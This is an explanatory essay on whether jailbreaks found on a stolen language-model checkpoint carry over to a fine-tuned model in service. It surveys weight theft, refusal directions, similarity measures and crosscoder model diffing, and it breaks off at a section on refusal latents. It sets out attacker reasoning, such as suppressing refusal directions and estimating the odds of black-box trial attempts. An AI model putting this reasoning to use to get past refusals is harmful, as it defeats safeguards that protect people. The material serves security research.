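# How similar fine-tuned language models stay to the checkpoint they came from, and whether attacks carry over

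## The stolen checkpoint and the modified model in service

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, adapt an assistant to a task such as customer service, and release updates. The fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original, though much of its internal structure appears to stay the same. Researchers have tried to measure how much is preserved, and their results bear on a practical security question, which is whether attacks developed on one model also work on the other.

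Suppose someone steals a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. The developer continues training and some months later serves a modified model to the public. The thief can still study the old copy at leisure, but does what they learn apply to the model in service? The question matters most for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

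### The theft

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) described the threat in a study that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Training a leading model is expensive (the study cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4), but RAND estimates that running one costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. So for anyone who obtains the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

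Few thefts of model weights are known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters story about a congressman's letters to the large American AI companies, also mentions few cases of stolen weights, but many reports of Chinese firms training their own models on the outputs of Western ones. A firm that does this gets new weights, but no copy of the Western model's checkpoint to inspect.

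In a more recent and closer case, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, lists model weights among the data affected, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* adds that the intruders in some cases reached "partially created" models. An unfinished model is a checkpoint that its owner will presumably keep training.

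A thief who can run the copy freely may still have reason to attack the served model. The served model may be more capable than the copy, and it may also have access that the copy lacks, such as the ability to read customers' documents or operate their software. To exploit that capability or access, the thief has to get past the served model's refusals.

### Weights, activations and directions

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines weights as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. Weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. But the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while turning input into output, change from one prompt to the next.

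A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically with thousands of entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer computes an update from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector. If x is the vector before the layer and g is the update, the vector afterwards is x + g. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a late layer can still use what an early one contributed.

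After its last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position, h, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) write this step as softmax(Wh + b) in *One Leak Away*, a study of whether jailbreaks carry over from a model to its fine-tuned variants. The matrix W and the vector b are weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The model picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

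A direction is a line through the space that contains these vectors. Some concepts appear to correspond to directions. If v is a vector of length 1 along the line, the dot product of v and x roughly measures how strongly the concept is present at that point in the computation. The most important example for security is the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a chat model declines a request. Finding such a direction requires white-box access, which means having the weights and so being able to inspect every activation and every gradient (the rate at which an output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly).

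### From base model to assistant

Training usually runs through several stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not yet been tuned to answer questions or to decline them.

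Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective but changes the data, so the model learns to predict good answers in example conversations, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system (often shaped by people's preferences) grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tan and colleagues attribute both conversational ability and "safety alignment" to these later stages.

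Researchers use terms for the source model loosely. Tan and colleagues call theirs "pretrained" although it has already gone through alignment and refuses harmful requests. The neutral term is "starting checkpoint", which means the model from which somebody trained a variant, whether or not it was already a chat model.

### How the copy and the served model may be related

The thief may hold a base model while the developer serves the chat version. In that case, the served model learned its refusals in later training that the stolen copy lacks. The copy has few refusals, if any, so testing a jailbreak on it makes little sense. The thief can instead fine-tune the copy into a stand-in for the served model. Tan and colleagues similarly allow their attacker to train substitute variants from the starting checkpoint, using data unrelated to the target's task.

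Or the thief may hold a chat model while the developer serves a later update from the same base. If the developer continued training from the leaked checkpoint, the served model is a descendant whose refusal mechanism developed from the old one. If the developer went back to the base model and repeated the fine-tuning with better data, the two chat models are siblings, and each learned to refuse in its own training run. Tan and colleagues study a service provider that fine-tunes an aligned public model on a private dataset, so their results bear more directly on a descendant than on a sibling.

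The developer may also have pretrained the served model from new random weights, in which case nobody can assume that it shares a lineage with the stolen checkpoint. The two models might still resemble each other, since companies tend to reuse their data and methods, but someone would need to show that. They are also harder to compare, because there is no reason to expect entry 1,207 in one model's vectors to correspond to entry 1,207 in the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), explains that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons in a network as arbitrary. A direction that the thief found in the stolen copy is a list of such entries, so it has no particular meaning in the new model without some translation between the two spaces.

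Even then, access to the weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its work on weights. This is useful to a competitor, but it helps someone looking for a jailbreak much less than a model closely related to the target would.

### Three meanings of "similar"

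If two models have the same architecture, we can compare their weights by subtracting one set from the other and measuring the size of the difference. This measurement is informative mainly when the models share an ancestor, because reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, can make its list of weights look quite different without changing the function it computes.

Two models can be similar in their activations. Klabunde and colleagues formalise this by feeding the same inputs to both models and recording the activations at a chosen layer. This produces a matrix for each model, with one row per input and one column per neuron in the layer. A measure of representational similarity then scores the pair of matrices, and the score depends heavily on which differences the measure ignores, such as a rotation of the whole space.

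Two models can also be similar in their input-output behaviour, which Klabunde and colleagues call functional similarity. Their survey covers this for classifiers, where one can compare the probabilities two models assign to the same classes. For jailbreaks, the outcome of interest is cruder. Tan and colleagues have a language model score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Their transfer success rate is the share of attack prompts whose responses score 1 on both the source model and the target.

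If two models give different outputs for the same input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer alone accounts for the difference. But two models can produce the same outputs through quite different activations. A high similarity score for activations does not guarantee the same outputs either, because the score may miss the differences that affect them.

Similarity in behaviour is the sense closest to the security question, but a reassuring or alarming score can still mislead because it only measures agreement on the inputs that somebody chose to test. Two models may agree on ten thousand ordinary requests and still respond differently to a strange string of characters assembled by an optimisation procedure, which is the kind of input a jailbreak search may find.

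### Only inputs cross

A thief who has a copy of the model can retrain it, suppress a direction in its activations or remove its refusals altogether. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that the safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless", and the same reasoning applies to a model whose weights were stolen.

None of this changes the served model, which runs on the developer's machines. The thief can use it only as any customer can, by sending inputs and reading the outputs. Suppose the thief discovers that suppressing one direction makes the copy comply with every request. That discovery is useless by itself against the served model, because the thief can't suppress anything there. It becomes useful only if it leads to an input that produces the same effect.

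An attacker can carry only inputs from the copy to the served model, so a finding about internal structure matters for this security question only if it helps predict which inputs will work. Some findings may do this. For example, Tan and colleagues report that a simple linear classifier, using only the starting checkpoint's activations, can separate jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned variants from those that do not. A high similarity score between two models is not enough by itself, because it doesn't show which inputs will work.

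How well the prediction has to work depends on what the thief can do with the served model. Tan and colleagues assume the hardest case for the attacker, no-box access, in which the attacker cannot send the target any trial queries. A thief with an ordinary customer account has black-box access instead, and can try candidates and watch the responses. This makes a modest transfer rate more dangerous, because the thief does not need most attacks to work. If each candidate had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, 20 candidates would give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real candidates resemble one another, so they would tend to fail together, and the true figure would probably be lower. The developer might also notice the repeated attempts.

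### From a small change to a surviving attack

The case for worrying about a stolen checkpoint often depends on several plausible steps, any of which can fail while the others hold. The argument is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the model keeps its features (the properties of the input that its activations encode), so it keeps the mechanism that produces refusals, so an attack on that mechanism still works.

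A small change to a layer's weights can substantially change how the layer treats some features. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns and random entries, and let S be the size of W, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The layer turns a typical input of length 1 into an output of length about S/64, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Now add to W a change of size S/64, about 1.6 per cent of S, that affects only the part of an input that lies along one direction v. Inputs at right angles to v produce the same output as before, but an input of length 1 along v picks up an extra vector of length S/64, about as long as the layer's entire original output.

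Even if an update preserves a model's features, it may not preserve the safety mechanism that uses them. The updated model may still represent that a request concerns explosives along the same direction in activation space, while its refusals depend on that information in a different way. This is especially likely between siblings, which inherit the same features from the base model but learn to use them in separate rounds of fine-tuning.

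An attack developed on a stolen checkpoint can fail on the served model even if the refusal mechanism is still intact. In an example much simpler than any real model, suppose both versions refuse whenever the activation along one fixed direction exceeds a threshold. The stolen copy's threshold is 3. A plainly harmful request scores 5, but the thief finds a wording that scores 2.5, so the copy complies. Further training leaves the direction unchanged but lowers the served model's threshold to 2. The attack now fails, although a comparison of the two directions would show a perfect match. The developer may also filter the served model's inputs and outputs, and the stolen weights would not include those filters.

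If an attack carries over from a checkpoint to a fine-tuned model, shared lineage may not be the reason, since models of separate origin can learn from similar text and be vulnerable to similar attacks. A test of inheritance therefore needs unrelated models as a control. Tan and colleagues included one and found that jailbreaks developed on a variant's own starting checkpoint carried over significantly better than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. This suggests that lineage causes some of the transfer, but the comparison cannot by itself show whether the attacks survived because the refusal mechanism did.

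## Measuring similarity, and what a high score leaves open

### Distance between weights

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the distance between the weights of base models and those of their instruct versions, "instruct" being the usual label for a version tuned to follow instructions. They define the relative gap between the two as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

where W_B and W_I are the base and instruct weights and each sum runs over all the entries. Identical models have a gap of 0, and the gap approaches 1 if one model's weights dwarf the other's. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the average gap was 0.016. All the pairs they measured came in below 0.05, and larger models had smaller gaps. Since the denominator adds up both models, a gap of 0.016 means that the average change was about 3.2 per cent of the average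 weight.

Changes of this kind can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference in weights between the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With no further training, accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose by 46.9 per cent and overtook Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1. The weights of a text predictor and an assistant may differ by only a few per cent on average. The gap σ measures the total size of the change, but not which computations changed.

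The closeness does have practical consequences. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned base models and then added the resulting weight changes to the matching instruct models. For Qwen-3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the average benchmark score was 69.4, compared with 65.7 when they fine-tuned the instruct model directly. An update learned on one model was still useful on the other, at least for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, though the benchmarks did not cover refusals.

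### Cosine similarity of activations

To compare activations, we can give both models the same input and take the vectors x and y at the same layer and token position. Their cosine similarity is the dot product of x and y divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, so doubling every entry of y leaves the score unchanged. It also compares each entry of x with the same entry of y, so it suits a checkpoint and a model fine-tuned from it, but not models that don't share a starting checkpoint.

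*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies the measure to two versions of OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a language model. One version outputs its movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. On identical images, the cosine fell from 0.997 at layer 16 to 0.980 at layer 28, and it was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Each cosine compares activations averaged over 50 images from one set of tasks. If fine-tuning moved the activation one way on some images and the opposite way on others, the shifts would partly cancel and the score would stay high.

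### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids matching entries across models. It asks instead whether two models arrange the same set of inputs in the same way. Let X and Y be the two models' activation matrices for the same n inputs, with one row per input, and subtract from each column its mean. For these centred matrices, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

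where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. *SliceFine* (2025) uses this form to track how far fine-tuning moves each layer.

CKA can be pictured as a comparison of two tables, one for each model. Each table lists the dot products between the centred activations of every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables when each is read as one long list of numbers. The score is high when both models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. For example, both might place a question about tax close to a question about accounting and far from a question about whales.

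Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole space does not change the table, and scaling every activation by the same factor does not change the score. The two models' vectors can also have different numbers of dimensions. These properties are useful for comparing unrelated models, but they mean the score ignores how each representation is oriented, which matters to an attacker. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider networks that compute the same function through differently oriented representations. If the two representations differ only by a rotation, CKA is exactly 1, even though a direction copied from one network may mean nothing in the other.

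CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose a model's activations vary along just two directions, with a hundred times as much variance along one as along the other, and fine-tuning replaces the values along the weaker direction with unrelated values of the same size. The score depends on squared variances, so the weaker direction counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the stronger one, and CKA falls only to about 0.9999. If the weaker direction controlled refusal, fine-tuning would have scrambled it with almost no effect on the score.

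Small samples can also raise the score. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each and got a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors with that many entries are almost at right angles to one another, so the only large numbers in each set's table of dot products are on the diagonal, where each vector is multiplied by itself. The diagonals match even though the two sets are unrelated. For random data like these, the score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of entries per vector and n is the number of inputs, which gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Debiased CKA, a corrected version that leaves out the diagonals and adjusts for their absence, gave the same data a score of 0.001.

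### Agreement on nearest neighbours

To compare 20 models of different sizes and families, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how often two models agree on which prompts are closest to a given prompt. They ran 10,000 ordinary instructions through each model as prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, about 80 per cent of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 prompts with the closest activations in that model. The score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either.

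If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is only 0.33, because each prompt's two lists contain 150 distinct neighbours between them and 50 of those are shared. Like CKA, the measure ignores rotation and overall scale. It also ignores exact distances, so a prompt's representation can move without changing the score as long as the lists of neighbours stay the same.

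Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts so that refusal mechanisms would not influence the score. The score is therefore a better measure of general similarity, but it does not measure how similarly the two models respond to harmful requests.

### Recognising a model's descendants

Developers have a commercial reason to measure similarity, because they want to know whether somebody has repackaged their model as a new one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, proposed CKA as a fingerprint for this purpose. They ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, through Llama-2-7b and through a range of suspect models, and compared the activations at layer 18. For six models that other developers had trained further from Llama-2-7b, they found:

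| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Cosine between all weights | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million | 0.9979 | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama 7b | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.9962 |

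The weight cosine falls sharply while CKA barely changes. WizardMath's weight cosine of 0.0250 is suspiciously low, though, because another weight-based measure, which Zhang and colleagues computed from the last two layers, gave the same model 0.9994. The low figure may therefore reflect a problem in aligning the two sets of weights more than a real change in them. For Llemma, both weight-based measures fell, the second to 0.2257.

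The scores in the CKA column are useful for proving that a model descends from a particular checkpoint, but they are a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Llemma had 140,000 times as much further training as the finance model, yet its score is slightly higher.

The fingerprint also survived more drastic changes, including pruning and merging. Versions of Llama-2-7b that developers had pruned to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters scored between 0.93 and 1.00. A Japanese model made by merging the weights of three others scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with each of its parents. Zhang and colleagues could still recognise Llama-2-7b after removing up to 90 per cent of its parameters in blocks, when its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had become very high. A model can evidently pass a similarity test after losing much of its ability to predict text.

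Zhang and colleagues reported a CKA of 0.22 between Llama-2-7b and unrelated models at layer 18. Later tests found a less clear separation between related and unrelated models. Tang and colleagues followed the same procedure with the base and instruct versions of seven newer models, and related pairs averaged 0.843 while unrelated pairs averaged 0.718. Debiasing lowered the averages to 0.801 and 0.646, but the ranges still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruct version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced REEF and found a similar limit. Ranking candidates by CKA put the right source model first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21.

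Some of the disagreement with the original results may come from the choice of models, since Zhang and colleagues built most of their tests around Llama-2-7b. But Tang and colleagues also have evidence that training makes unrelated models more alike. Debiased CKA between the seven base models, averaged over layers, was 0.69, and it fell to 0.46 when they replaced all the weights with random ones but kept the architectures. Models trained on similar text probably learn to represent it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues therefore base their fingerprint on how a model's activations change from layer to layer, including how strongly each layer updates them.

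A score of 0.7 or 0.8 between the stolen checkpoint and the served model would therefore be weak evidence of inheritance. The thief could not compute the score, because it requires the served model's activations. The developer can compute it, and researchers can compute such scores for open-weight models.

### Differences by layer and by training method

A single score for a whole model can hide large differences between layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo2-32B stays above 0.98 from layer 0 to layer 56. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models before and after fine-tuning and finds the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA falls to between 0.7 and 0.9. The robot controllers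 showed the same pattern.

Similarity also depends on the task. *SliceFine* varied the rank of the update, which limits how many independent directions a change to a weight matrix can have. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA stayed high in the final layer even at larger ranks. On judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability, it fell as the rank grew, mostly in the upper layers.

Someone with only the starting checkpoint may be able to guess which layers fine-tuning will change. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA to compare layers within a model and find points where the representation changes sharply from one layer to the next. Fine-tuning is most likely to modify the layers at those points.

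The training method may matter as much as the amount of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They measured similarity to the starting model with a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They argue that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning preserved old skills about as well as reinforcement learning did, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

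*PRISM* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It follows three models through mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected data after the main pretraining, and then reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed the representations by amounts that depended on the model, layer and kind of text. After reinforcement learning, CKA with the mid-trained model was still above 0.998 at every layer.

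So if a developer updates a stolen model mainly by reinforcement learning, the served version will probably stay closer to the thief's copy than if the developer uses supervised fine-tuning on outside data. Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. The 0.56 in *RL's Razor* and the 0.98 for OLMo2-32B both describe supervised fine-tuning, but they come from different measures, models and tasks.

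### How an attack can fail at a similarity of 0.999

Suppose again that a model refuses whenever its activation along one direction exceeds a threshold, here 1.2. Let r be a vector of length 1 along that direction. The thief has found a wording for a harmful request that produces an activation of length 10 with a component of 1.0 along r, which is below the threshold, so the stolen copy complies.

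This time fine-tuning leaves the threshold where it was and only adds 0.5 along r. The component becomes 1.5, which is above the threshold, and the served model refuses. To get the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, split the old one into its component along r and the rest. The rest has a squared length of 100 − 1 = 99, so:

- the dot product of old and new is 1.0 × 1.5 + 99 = 100.5
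- the new length is √(1.5² + 99), or about 10.06
- the cosine is 100.5 / (10 × 10.06), or about 0.999

The activation has turned by less than three degrees and the attack no longer works.

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap might not detect the change. If fine-tuning added 0.5 to every prompt's activation, CKA would remove it by subtracting the column means, and the score would be exactly 1. The distances between prompts would not change, so the nearest-neighbour overlap would also be 1.

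An attack can still carry over when the similarity score is low. Suppose fine-tuning instead adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to both r and the old activation. The cosine drops to 0.894, but the component along r is still 1.0, so the attack still works.

The example shows that an average similarity score is a poor guide because it pools all directions, while the outcome here depends on one. It also pools all inputs, most of which are far from the threshold. A plainly harmful request with a component of 4 is refused before and after the update, and a request for a soup recipe with a component of −3 is answered both times. Only prompts that started between 0.7 and 1.2 switch between refusal and an answer. Few ordinary prompts may fall in that range, but a jailbreak search could easily end there, because it can stop as soon as the copy complies.

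Testing on harmful text would help only partly. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Descendants of Llama-2-7b still scored higher than unrelated models, although the difference shrank from about 0.8 to 0.5. But toxic statements are not jailbreaks, and they may not be near the point where a model switches from refusing to complying.

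The result also depends on how far below the threshold the attack had pushed the component. If the thief had kept searching until the component was down to 0.3, the same update would have raised it only to 0.8, and the served model would have complied. The cosine between the old and new activations would again have been about 0.999.

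## Crosscoder comparisons of base and chat models

Similarity scores don't show which concepts fine-tuning has changed. To find out, researchers try to split the activations into separate concepts and work out which ones the two models share. They call this model diffing, after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines of a file have changed.

### Sparse dictionaries

At each token, the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, is a vector with 2,304 entries. The model probably represents far more than 2,304 concepts. It can do this because only a few concepts matter at any one token, so their directions can overlap slightly without causing much confusion. As a result, researchers can rarely assign a clear meaning to a single entry.

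A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover the concepts. It is a long list of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, and it approximates each activation h as a weighted sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

in which almost all the weights f are zero and b is a constant vector. Each vector, together with the rule that computes its weight, is a latent. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary from millions of activations. Its encoder computes the weights from h, and its decoder contains the vectors. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active, or how strongly. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent's weight is highest and guess what it represents. A label such as "harmful request" is therefore always somebody's interpretation.

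Training a separate dictionary for each model and matching up the latents afterwards can show differences that the models don't have. Training involves randomness, so two dictionaries can divide the same concepts differently even if the models are identical.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models at once. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. To compare a base model with its chat version, a crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer for the same text, h_base and h_chat. Its encoder combines them into one weight for each latent j:

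f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + c_j)

The vectors e and the constant c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both models share the weight f_j, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs the base activation by adding up f_j d_j,base over all latents, and the chat activation by adding up f_j d_j,chat, with a constant vector for each model. Training minimises

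‖error in base‖² + ‖error in chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector. The last term is the sparsity penalty, usually called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. It makes each latent costly in proportion to its weight and the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base decoder vector for it would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that vector to nothing. Comparing the two lengths should therefore show where each concept belongs. The relative norm difference does this on a scale from 0 to 1:

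Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only if its Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. A chat-only latent may therefore still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector, and the two vectors of a shared latent may differ in length by up to a fifth. These labels don't depend on whether the two vectors point the same way.

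Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and the remaining 99 per cent or so shared. The two models' decoder vectors were closely aligned for almost all of the shared latents, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way.

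They presented the work as preliminary and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents. If those latents represented what fine-tuning had added, more of them would probably relate to assistant behaviour.

### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues investigated whether the apparently new latents were real. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, with a dictionary of 73,728 latents trained on a mixture of web text and conversations. One crosscoder used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n token positions, it keeps the 100 × n largest values of f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) and sets the other weights to zero. Both versions had about 100 active latents per token, but they gave very different pictures of the same two models:

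| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. One, which they call complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty shrinks the base model's decoder vector to zero. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its latent has a weight of 1 whenever the concept occurs, and λ is 0.6. For a decoder vector of length s, the loss in the chat model is (1 − s)² + 0.6s, which is lowest at s = 0.7. In the base model it is (0.3 − s)² + 0.6s, which is lowest at s = 0. Δ is therefore 1, although the base model represents the concept at nearly a third of the chat model's strength. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

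The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept between separate latents. If a shared latent has weight α, its penalty is α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same vectors and weights would have the same total penalty and reconstruct both activations equally well, so L1 training doesn't favour the single shared latent. BatchTopK does, because it limits how many latents can be active and the pair counts as two.

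Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 per cent of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. So some of these concepts appear to have nearly the same direction in both models, but the models use them in different contexts.

### Latent scaling

To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat decoder vector and find the multiple β that best fits the base activations. That means minimising

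Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

over a large sample of tokens. They repeat the fit for the chat activations and divide the first β by the second. They call the ratio ν. It is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if the two models represent it equally.

To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, Minder and colleagues also fit the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, which is what the reconstruction misses. A high ratio for the reconstruction suggests decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept to the base model. A high ratio for the error suggests shrinkage. In the example with strengths of 1 and 0.3, the best multiples are 1/0.7 for the chat model and 0.3/0.7 for the base model, so the error ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength in the base model. They accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio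 is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so only about a third passed even this lenient threshold. Only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 had both below 0.2. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 1 of the 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6. This crosscoder also had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, so it found more new concepts than the L1 crosscoder even though far fewer of its latents were classified as chat-only.

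The pattern held for other models. In this table, "false" means a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medical version of Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
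| Reasoning version of a Qwen 1.5B model | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The medical and reasoning models most closely resemble an update of a stolen chat checkpoint, because their starting checkpoints had already been fine-tuned. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents with Δ above 0.9 for either.

### Whether the new latents affect behaviour

A latent can be specific to the chat model without mattering much to its answers. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 conversations. At layer 13, they took the base model's activation, added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its weight, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact chat model, which is 0 when the two match and grows as they move apart. If the chosen latents matter, adding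 them should reduce the divergence.

Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder by Δ. Adding the top half reduced the divergence over the second to tenth tokens of a response by 50 per cent, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6 per cent. The top half is about 2 per cent of the dictionary, so a small share of the latents accounts for much of the difference in how the two models begin their answers. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ reduced the divergence no more than those with a low Δ. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half reduced it almost as much as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

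The opening tokens of a response matter for jailbreaks because a model often refuses in its first few words. The base and chat models also differ most on these tokens, where the divergence was more than three times the average over full responses.

The crosscoder's dictionary leaves out some of the difference between the base and chat models. Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the opening tokens and 59 per cent over full responses. Minder and colleagues also kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the latents did. A list of chat-specific latents therefore doesn't fully describe what fine-tuning changed, even when every latent on it is genuinely chat-specific.

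Many of the changes are concentrated at template tokens, which separate a user's message from the model's reply. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues also tested a combination that used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This came as close to the chat model as adding the top half of the latents did, or slightly closer.

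### Latents for refusal

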